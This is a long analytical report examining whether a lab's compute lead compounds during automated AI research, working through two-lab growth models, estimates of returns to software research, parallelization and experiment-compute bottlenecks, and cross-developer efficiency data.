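The forecasters' estimates aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) also assumes that labor and experiment compute are about equally important, but Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with the modeling. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli takes the exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 directly from Greenblatt, but argues that the main result doesn't depend on them. Greenblatt describes the formula as a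 simplified version of the AI Futures Model with somewhat different constants. To double the overall pace of AI progress, researchers would have to work about 5 times faster under Greenblatt's constants and, as Greenblatt understands it, about 8 times faster under the AI Futures Model.

Company budgets offer a rough independent check. In a formula like Greenblatt's, a lab that spends its money efficiently divides it between inputs in proportion to their exponents. The rougher version has an exponent of 0.25 for hiring more people and 0.5 for buying more experiment compute, so the lab should spend twice as much on compute as on staff. *Why America Wins* reports that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor. If half of that compute serves customers, the ratio for research is about 3 to 1, and excluding the final training runs lowers it further. This is at least compatible with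 Greenblatt's numbers, but the check assumes that OpenAI knows how much each input is worth and can buy as much of either as it wants at the going price.

A better estimate would need data on how labs divide their compute and how quickly their methods improve as that division changes. Labs publish little of this. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and gave a snapshot of the company's own figures.

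## Does the advantage grow with time or stay the same size?

If two labs start from the same point and one consistently does research 1.9 times as fast, the gap between them grows every year, but the faster lab has always done 1.9 times as much research. Its advantage compounds only if being ahead makes it faster still. That might happen in AI research, since better algorithms make better automated researchers. How much the advantage compounds depends on the strength of that feedback and on whether the two labs are still adding chips.

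### Two labs with a fixed number of chips

A simple calculation separates speed from feedback. The two-lab calculations in this section are the report's own arithmetic, not published forecasts. They start from one formula:

dS/dt = v × S^f

S is the level of a lab's algorithms, and dS/dt is how fast that level is rising. The research speed v depends on the lab's compute. The exponent f is the feedback elasticity, the percentage by which dS/dt rises when S rises by 1%. Two opposing effects determine f. Better algorithms give the lab more capable AI researchers and more copies of them, which raises f, but finding those algorithms uses up the easy improvements, which lowers f.

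Suppose two labs start with equally good algorithms, so S is 1 for both. The laggard's v is 1 per year and the leader's is 1.9, Parrack's estimate for a lab with 3.5 times the chips. Neither lab adds chips or learns from the other. Both have the same f, and it never changes. The table shows how many times better the leader's algorithms are than the laggard's.

| Years from the start | f = 0.5 | f = 1 | f = 1.2 |
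|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 98 |
| 2.5 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 8,100 | no finite value |

With f at 0.5, the ratio rises slowly towards a limit of 3.6. For any f below 1, the limit is the speed ratio raised to the power 1/(1 − f), which is 1.9 squared when f is 0.5. The limit rises steeply as f approaches 1, reaching about 25 at an f of 0.8 and about 600 at 0.9, though the labs would need a very long time to get near those limits.

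When f is exactly 1, the ratio has no limit and grows about 2.5-fold every year. Above 1, each lab's progress accelerates by itself. With f at 1.2, the leader's curve reaches infinity after 2.6 years and the laggard's after 5.

In the same results, a lead can grow in years while it levels off as a ratio, or the reverse. Whatever f is, the laggard takes 1.9 times as long as the leader to reach any given level. With f at 0.5, it doesn't match the leader's year-10 algorithms until year 19, even though they were only about three times as good as its own in year 10. With f at 1.2, the laggard is never more than 2.4 years behind, yet the leader's algorithms become more than 100,000 times as good as its own.

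### What a ceiling does to the lead

There is a limit to how good algorithms can get, so Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include a ceiling in their simulation of a single lab where AI does all the research and compute stays fixed. They count software as doubling when it improves as much as it would from having twice as many AI copies. They estimate that software has recently doubled every three months and that, in their median case, full automation makes the doubling eight times faster.

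What happens next depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort improves software enough to supply more than the AI labor needed for the next doubling, so progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2 at the start. They assume it falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, which is 44 doublings away in the median case.

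With every setting at its median, r drops below 1 after about seven doublings. By then the pace of progress has risen by only about 16%. Nearly all of the speed in this case comes from the initial eightfold jump, and the feedback mostly keeps that speed from fading.

The same formula can describe two labs that automate their research on the same day. Suppose the laggard has the median settings and the leader is 1.9 times as fast. The leader's advantage grows to nearly nine doublings after four and a half months, equivalent to running over 400 times as many AI copies on the same chips. Then the advantage shrinks, because the leader is closer to the ceiling and slows down first. It falls to a little over five doublings after ten and a half months and about three after 19 months.

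If both labs face the same ceiling, the leader eventually loses its whole algorithmic advantage and keeps only its extra chips. The timing is very uncertain. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling anywhere from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated lab, and say the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

### When both labs keep adding chips

It is reasonable to assume a fixed stock of chips for an explosion that lasts a few months, but not for one that lasts several years, because labs keep buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

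Growth in compute changes the answer. Suppose the leader has nine times the laggard's chips and both labs triple their stock every year. The laggard then has as many chips as the leader had two years ago. If a lab's progress depends only on its own compute and its own past work, the laggard follows the leader's path two years later. The general rule is:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute)

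If two labs start level, this lag builds up gradually and then stops growing. With f above 1, though, the leader's progress may run away before the full lag has built up. The compute exponent doesn't appear in the rule, so the lag is the same whether extra chips speed up research a little or a lot.

The compute exponent does affect how much progress happens in those two years. With f at 0.5, the leader's algorithms settle at 9 times as good as the laggard's if the exponent is 0.5, and at 27 times as good if it is 0.75. When compute contributes more to research, both labs improve faster, so the same two-year lag means a larger gap in algorithm quality.

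At the actual growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, a ninefold lead in chips equals 1.8 years of growth, a 3.5-fold lead just over one year, and a twofold lead seven months. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the ninefold lead would equal 5.4 years. A general slowdown in chip production would therefore put the laggard more years behind, even if its share of the world's chips stayed the same.

The rule assumes that only compute grows. But in the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, staff at the leading labs also doubles or triples each year. If both labs have staffs of the same size that grow equally fast, the laggard is behind only on compute, and the lag is shorter. With Greenblatt's rougher exponents (0.5 for experiment compute and 0.25 for the number of researchers), and with staff growing 2.5-fold and chips tripling each year, the ninefold compute gap puts the laggard about 1.4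 years behind in algorithmic progress instead of two. Once AI does nearly all the research, staff size matters little and the two-year figure applies again.

Under the rule, a 3.5-fold lead amounts to about a year, which is longer than the "at least several months" that Anthropic claims for American systems. The rule's estimate is probably longer in part because it leaves out copying and learning from a rival.

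### How strong is the feedback today?

Cunningham and colleagues report that f has been well below 1 in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors. Those industries needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. AI could be different because its product can also do the research.

Their threshold, that one more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index must raise research productivity by at least 15%, comes from multiplying three quantities:

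1. The first is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency and total research effort to have both been tripling each year, so they set this at 1.
2. The second is the effect of capability on research, meaning the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index. They have almost no direct evidence on it.
3. The third is the effect of algorithms on capability. Across past models, each doubling of training compute added about 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same. In the units of the formula, this comes to 6.5.

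Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1, so the second quantity must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would be over the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

The estimate of 9% per point so far covers a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true average was probably lower. But the effect was growing during that period of more than a year, so the latest point may have added more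 than the earlier ones.

At 9%, the part of the loop that runs through AI capability has a little under 60% of the strength it needs. If f would be 0.5 without any help from AI, AI's help raises it to about 0.8. In the two-lab formula, a 1.9-fold advantage in speed then produces an advantage in algorithms that levels off at about 25-fold, which is very large but not self-accelerating.

Even if f is above 1, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which could produce growth spurts that end when the parts it helps less become bottlenecks. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already at 50% of its possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency.

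### Estimates of the returns to software research

Most other work estimates r instead of f. Both have their threshold at 1, but they are different numbers. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the conversion is:

f = 1 + p × (1 − 1/r)

Here p measures how much the pace of research rises with the amount of AI labor, and its median is 0.3. With p at 0.3, their range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, corresponds to f from 0.55 to 1.22, with 1.05 at the median r. The first and last columns of the two-lab table are therefore close to the ends of this range for f.

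In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns and significantly accelerate AI progress. Their estimates of r range from 1 to 4. Five months later, Davidson and Houlden published a median estimate of 1.2, which is near the bottom of that range and relies heavily on judgment.

They began with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They doubled it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. Then they lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find the easy improvements that each increase in hardware scale makes possible. Last, they subtracted 0.5 because returns would probably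 worsen by 2030, leaving 1.2. Without that subtraction the estimate is 1.7, but without the doubling it is about 0.6, so one debatable step can decide which side of the threshold it falls on.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the published estimates. The lowest central estimate, 0.83, is for computer chess and comes from a team led by Ege Erdil. The highest, 1.89, is for language models and comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which also gives 1.26 for computer vision. Most of the ranges include 1. Ho and Whitfill conclude that targeted experiments would do more to settle the question than further analysis of such weak data.

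Ho, in a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, sees errors in both directions in estimates of r. Several estimates assume that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. Ho's best guess is now closer to tenfold, which would raise r several times over. However, some of the measured progress came from methods that help only in larger training runs, and a lab with a fixed supply of chips couldn't rely on those gains continuing. On balance, Ho now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than before, but still possible.

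Tadepalli also argues that a single value of r hides two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration, which needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per chip on the tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the lab spreads the same AI labor over more tasks.

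Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The capability figure relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still left to humans.

Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. The inputs span the published evidence, which is too noisy to give a precise probability and comes from past rather than current AI development. The model also leaves out compute for experiments.

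The model covers only one lab, but its formulas can be applied to rivals with different numbers of chips. If capability is the weaker condition, the number of human researchers eventually limits research capacity and extra chips add almost nothing, whereas if efficiency is weaker, research capacity ends up proportional to the number of chips. Efficiency is weaker in 80% of the simulations, so in most of them a lab with more chips would still have an advantage in research capacity as automation advances.

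### Erdil's slower forecast

Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026 in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself through many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of compute. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance within three years because he thinks the evidence doesn't justify more confidence. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

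Erdil's odds imply less skepticism than they seem to. Erdil loosely describes the scenario as ten years of progress in six months. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, which begin only after AI has taken over all the research, ten years of progress takes four months or less in about 12% of runs and a year or less in about 18%. Kokotajlo's figure requires either much stronger feedback than Davidson and Houlden's median or a larger initial jump in speed.

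If Erdil is right, a compute lead will probably keep a lab ahead by a fairly steady amount of time for years, a little over one year if it has 3.5 times its rival's chips. But if Kokotajlo is right, it matters a great deal how far ahead the leader is on the day it automates its research. At Davidson and Houlden's median settings, a lab that automates a year before its rival completes 26 software doublings before the rival begins, equal to six and a half years of software progress at the recent pace. Even a three-month head start produces about nine doublings, as large a gap as the 1.9-fold speed advantage ever produces between labs that automate on the same day.

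## Which bottlenecks shrink a compute lead, and which preserve it?

A lab with a large automated workforce might have more AI researchers than it can usefully organize at once, or too few chips to test their ideas. Either problem would slow an intelligence explosion, but they have nearly opposite effects on a compute lead. If a lab can't organize the AI researchers it already runs, it gains little from chips that run more of them, so the leader's advantage shrinks. More chips help a lot when experiments are the bottleneck, so the leader can keep its advantage even while progress slows for everyone.

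Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) treat duplicated effort, compute for experiments and slow training runs as separate frictions in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such developers employ now. This suggests that the problem of organizing so many AI researchers could appear as soon as AI reaches that level.

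### A ceiling on parallel work

If a company doubles its workers, machines and land, it can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. Doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the progress, because making the same discovery again adds nothing. Trammell (2026) builds an argument on this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

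The usual models use a parallelization penalty to account for duplicated work, but a lab in them can still go as fast as it likes if it adds enough researchers. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory trying to make robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

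Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and putting the results back together. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is an example. The scarcer input sets the pace:

effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, what parallelization technology can absorb)

AI research would hit such a ceiling for two reasons. The first is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some steps can't begin until others finish. A training run is a long sequence of calculations, each needing the result of the one before. Extra chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but don't necessarily finish any one of them sooner.

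Quadrupling a lab's chips can speed up its research much less if it can already run many experiments at once. Suppose a lab is looking for the best of 1,000 settings, and each week-long experiment shows only whether the best setting is higher or lower than the one tried. A lab that runs one experiment at a time halves the range every week and needs ten weeks. With four times the chips, it could run four at a time, cut the range to a fifth every week, and finish in five weeks. But a lab that runs 100 at a time needs two weeks, and would still need two if it had enough chips to run 400.

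The other reason is that researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. Copies of one model tend to duplicate work because they share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. But AI copies can start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment logs. Developers may also learn to make them more varied than a human team. Trammell thinks switching to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together, but there would still be a limit.

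*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that insight is fundamentally serial, so extra copies help with routine engineering but not with new architectures or theories. An AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person could still fit a year of such thinking into a few days. The claim that extra copies don't help seems too strong, since researchers who pursue different hypotheses at the same time can shorten a search even if each of them thinks serially. But if it is even partly right, a compute lead helps with the hardest research mainly by making each copy faster. Extra chips are better at adding copies than at speeding each one up. In the early-2027 calculation based on Dean's forecast, doubling the chips while holding the number of copies fixed made each copy only about 40% faster.

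The time it takes to complete one round of self-improvement also limits progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and shows that progress can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. The earlier two-lab curves, which reach infinity within a few years, therefore can't be taken literally. If every generation takes at least three months, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it stays finite. If the same minimum applies to both labs, the leader can use its extra chips to make each generation better than its rival's, but not to fit more generations into a year.

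### What the ceiling does to two labs

Whether the ceiling matters depends on how fast it rises as research goes on. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the ceiling never gets in the way and the usual models hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technology that the research is about, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
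- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

These cases involve a single research effort, but the same rule can apply to rivals. Suppose the laggard can run 200,000 copies and the leader 800,000. If coordination methods allow each to use at most a million copies, the leader has four times the usable workforce. If the limit is 400,000, the leader has twice the usable workforce, and if it is 200,000, the leader has no labor advantage. When research inputs grow faster than the limit, the leader hits it first, and its advantage then shrinks until the laggard reaches the limit too.

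If a ceiling on parallel work leaves the leader with surplus chips, the leader could move them to experiments, to larger training runs or to running fewer copies at higher speed. It might also raise its own ceiling, because a lab can learn to manage 400,000 agents only once it has enough chips to run them. A ceiling on parallel work therefore makes a compute lead less valuable, but only an unusually strict ceiling would make the lead worthless.

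Nobody knows where the ceiling is. Trammell thinks research has usually run short of researchers before it ran short of ways to coordinate them, so historical data are little help in finding it. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. They would also give a direct estimate of how much a lab gains from running more copies than its rival.

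### Can more thinking replace experiments?

How much a shortage of experiments slows research depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough AI labor can make up for a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and progress on a fixed stock of chips has a maximum speed however much labor the lab adds. At 0, the lab needs them in fixed proportions, as a trucking company needs a driver for each truck.

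Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for AI labs. They assume that a lab chooses the cheapest mix of staff and research compute that will produce the research it wants. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a lab will buy much more compute per employee if it can easily swap one for the other, but will hardly change its mix if it needs fixed proportions. If compute per employee rises by 2% whenever wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is 2.

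Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, in 27 observations, each of one lab in one year. They take headcounts from a business database, and wages from company accounts where these exist and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and similar sources. They price compute at the rental rates of the chips that each lab was probably using.

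The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. A second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the lab's largest models, so the number a lab can run is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the lab could also run more experiments near the size of its largest models.

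The same data support opposite answers because the two versions price compute differently. One uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. Labs bought much more compute per employee, as they would if it replaced labor. The other uses the price of an experiment near the frontier, which rose faster than wages because frontier models grew so quickly. Labs still devoted a growing share of their spending to these experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't work without them.

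Whitfill and Wu calculate that if the elasticity is below 1, an explosion on fixed chips requires better algorithms to make further improvements so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers could trigger an explosion. They consider this fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a ratio from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every lab in every year. As they acknowledge, this especially weakens the test of the second version, because a fixed ratio makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant by assumption. The ratio is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to the final training runs of released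 models, although the two figures may define training differently.

The baseline result is fragile too. It falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. With a different calculation of compute prices it falls to 0.89, which would make labor and compute mild complements. That result is on the other side of 1, the threshold that matters most for an explosion, although Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check. The study also assumes that all researchers are equally skilled and fast, so it can't show how far a more intelligent AI could make do with fewer experiments.

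A fixed supply of compute can prevent an intelligence explosion even if it sets no maximum research speed. When the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 1, adding labor always speeds up research, but by less than it would if compute grew too. When *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute two-thirds of the weight, its estimate of the returns to software research falls to about a third, which is too low to sustain an acceleration.

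Elasticities from other models don't necessarily measure the same thing. Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, for example, is the elasticity between research tasks. Human work is the scarce input in that model, and AI relieves the shortage by learning to do more of the tasks. But automation can relieve a shortage of chips for experiments only by making the experiments need fewer chips or by finding ways to make progress without them.

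### Davidson's case against a hard compute bottleneck

Tom Davidson had argued a few months earlier that AI could do both. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to Epoch AI researchers who had used an elasticity of 0.7 taken from American manufacturing. Davidson uses the standard formula, weighting labor and compute equally, to calculate how fast progress could go if a lab had unlimited AI labor but no new chips.

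| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Maximum speed, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1.00 | 0 | no maximum |

The maximum speed becomes very sensitive to the elasticity as the elasticity approaches 1. Economists' estimates for other industries imply maximum speeds from about 2 to 100 times today's. These estimates come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply AI labor by a factor of thousands or more.

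One of Davidson's replies is that the scarce input is experiments, and a lab can run more of them on the same chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the lab can train twice as many models of a given capability. AI researchers could also design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models. Some improvements, such as better software for using an existing model, may not need large experiments.

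This reply works only if small experiments are informative, and Davidson argues from history that they are. Over the previous decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. If such experiments were the main constraint, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson argues that it didn't. The argument shows that labs can make progress with fewer near-frontier experiments, but not that small ones are enough for every discovery, because research staff grew over the same period and may have offset the loss. Small experiments would also miss scale-dependent innovations, whose benefits grow with the compute used in training. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed for similar reasons, though they note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

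*When Decades Become Days*, a skeptical commentary on *AI 2027* from Second Thoughts, illustrates what a 2,500-fold speedup might require. AIs would have to choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each, avoid bugs that would have spoiled half of them, and use 25 times less compute per experiment. Together these gains multiply to 2,500, but Second Thoughts considers any one of them a remarkable achievement.

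Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so limited compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but might well stop the later ones. The AI Futures Model's value of −0.155 is within this range. Davidson defends the possibility of an explosion, but very tentatively gives only a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

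Running experiments on less compute doesn't by itself reduce a compute lead. If the leader has four times the laggard's chips and both labs learn to run experiments on 25 times less compute, the leader can still run four times as many. If only the laggard learns how, it can run about six times as many as the leader. Experiment efficiency helps a laggard catch up only if it gets ahead in efficiency, or if both labs can run more experiments than they can use.

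### Where the 25-fold estimate comes from

The authors of *AI 2027* expect a tight bottleneck too, though not an absolute one. The thousandfold workforce that speeds up their algorithmic progress only 25 times is roughly 30 times as many researchers, each working 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland build up the speedup in four steps:

1. Everyone at the lab works 30 times as fast, but the lab has no more chips. Each researcher then has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work. They estimate that this reduces progress per hour of work to 22% of normal, so the overall speedup is about 7 instead of 30.
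2. The lab also gets 30 times as many researchers. By brainstorming what the extra labor could do, they estimate a further factor of 3, with a range of 1.5 to 6.
3. Every researcher becomes as good as the lab's best. This adds a factor of 2.5, based on a survey of eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
4. The AI researchers are nearly identical, so they share blind spots. They guess that this multiplies the pace by 0.25 to 0.95, roughly halving it.

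The result is 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139. A different survey, of five people who had worked at leading AI companies, gave 24 after adjustments. But Kokotajlo and Lifland got 417 when they multiplied their guesses for individual improvements, such as smaller experiments and better debugging. They rejected that figure because it felt too high.

The 22% in the first step has little support. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median estimate was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, reasoning that research at leading labs depends more on compute, and then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute.

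The 25-fold estimate reflects both bottlenecks. A shortage of experiments explains the entire loss in step 1, since that step adds no researchers to coordinate. Duplicated work contributes to the losses in steps 2 and 4, so the losses don't all support the claim that chips determine who does research fastest. If the 30 extra copies add little because they repeat one another's work, the leader's extra copies add little for the same reason.

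The estimate also doesn't imply that progress is close to a maximum, because steadily diminishing returns with no maximum could produce the same 25-fold speedup. If research speed grows as labor raised to a power of about 0.47, each thousandfold increase in labor multiplies speed by about 25.

### A small example with two labs

A shortage of experiments is a good reason to doubt a very fast explosion, but a weaker reason to doubt the value of a compute lead. Suppose the leader has four times the laggard's experiment compute, and both labs begin with human staffs of the same size and quality. AI then multiplies research labor by 1,000. The table applies Davidson's formula to this case, with labor and compute weighted equally.

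| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard's speedup from 1,000 times the labor | 2.0 | 10 | 266 |
| Leader's speed ÷ laggard's, before automation | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| The same ratio, if both labs have 1,000 times the labor | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| The same ratio, if the leader has four times the laggard's AI labor | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labor only doubles the laggard's speed. There is no explosion, but the leader's advantage still rises from 1.6 to 4.0. Both labs now have more researchers than they can supply with experiments, so their relative speed depends on how many experiments each can run.

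At an elasticity of 2, the laggard speeds up 266-fold. If both labs have equal amounts of AI labor, the leader's extra experiments hardly matter, because its rival can use AI labor in their place. But AI researchers also run on chips. If the leader has four times as many chips, it has four times as much AI labor and can run four times as many experiments, so it is four times as fast at any elasticity.

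These ratios leave out the ordinary losses from doing more work in parallel. If we account for those losses with the compute exponents of 0.5 to 0.75 discussed earlier, a fourfold compute lead makes research 2 to 2.8 times as fast. A tight shortage of experiments slows both labs, but the leader is still faster.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* takes the extreme case and assumes that only experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, so AI researchers contribute nothing. As the paper notes, this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. It also makes progress follow the growth of compute, so halving the growth rate of a lab's compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks its AI can do. Using OpenAI's projection that its compute will grow more slowly after about 2028, the paper predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability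 in 2033 instead of 2029.

A shortage of experiments weakens Anthropic's argument that the advantage from a compute lead compounds. Better algorithms then do less to speed up the search for the next ones, which lowers the feedback elasticity. The leader may stay faster than its rival without its relative speed advantage growing. Even a severe shortage would do less to weaken Anthropic's argument that a compute lead makes research faster.

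### When the leader's advantage shrinks anyway

The example assumes that the leader can use everything its chips provide. If a ceiling on parallel work leaves both labs with the same amount of usable labor, the third row of the table applies instead of the fourth. The leader's advantage is still 4.0 at an elasticity of 0.5, but only 1.1 at an elasticity of 2. A compute lead is therefore least valuable when AI labor can easily replace experiments but labs can't coordinate more of that labor.

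Serial depth, the number of experiments that must run one after another, could remove the advantage even if experiments are essential. In the search through 1,000 settings, the lab that ran 400 experiments a week finished no sooner than the lab that ran 100. If most important research works the same way, both labs spend their time waiting for results. Chan and colleagues point out that training runs can take three months or more, though labs can shorten the wait by improving a model after its main training run. They found no direct evidence on how much such delays would limit progress.

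The calculation also assumes that the labs have equally good researchers and don't know each other's results. A lagging lab that has better research taste or knows which of the leader's ideas failed needs fewer chips to make the same discoveries.

Finally, a slower explosion gives the laggard more time to get chips. AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its export controls poorly, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. The group expects China to be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion doesn't come until the 2030s. A shortage of experiments could cause such a delay. The leader would stay ahead as long as it had more chips, but it would have to keep its chip lead for years longer.

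## Have labs with more compute found better algorithms faster?

If chips speed up research, the labs with the most chips should already be improving their methods faster than other labs. Labs publish too little about their research compute to test this directly, so researchers rely on released models, small experiments and the history of particular inventions. This evidence suggests that labs with more compute gain more from some of the best methods, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they find those methods faster.

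### Who gets the most from each chip?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, come closest to comparing developers directly. They collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They split the differences in scores into four parts: training compute, progress that all developers share, a fixed advantage for each developer, and a remainder for each model. They express each developer's advantage as a compute factor, which is 10 if its models score as well as other models trained with ten times the compute.

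Compute matters most at the frontier. The best model in the first part of the period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last part was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. Compute explains 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's. Progress shared across the field was worth a factor of 7.5, while OpenAI's advantage over Meta was worth a factor of only about 2. So although chips may also have helped research, in this period they improved the best models mainly through larger training runs.

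Differences between developers matter more among smaller models, where some developers need up to 61 times less compute than others. The table converts the study's regression results into compute factors. "Large" models are those in the upper half of the major developers' models by training compute.

| Developer | All models, compared with small developers | Large models only, compared with DeepSeek |
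|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | under 0.001 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 1.3 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 0.6 |
| xAI | 13 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 2.4 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 0.2 |
| Google | 6 | 1.1 |
| Meta | 5 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 1 |

The first column doesn't follow compute. Microsoft and Nvidia have plenty of chips, but so do Google and Meta, which are near the bottom. Mertens and colleagues also checked whether developers of larger models are more efficient. Their estimate suggests they are less efficient, but it is too imprecise to mean much. It also relies on model size, which is a poor guide to research compute because a company with many chips may choose to release small models.

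Some of the efficiency at the top of that column probably comes from larger models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on synthetic data, and Epoch AI points out that training compute figures usually leave out the larger model that produced such data. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A company with a strong large model can therefore look very efficient at training small ones.

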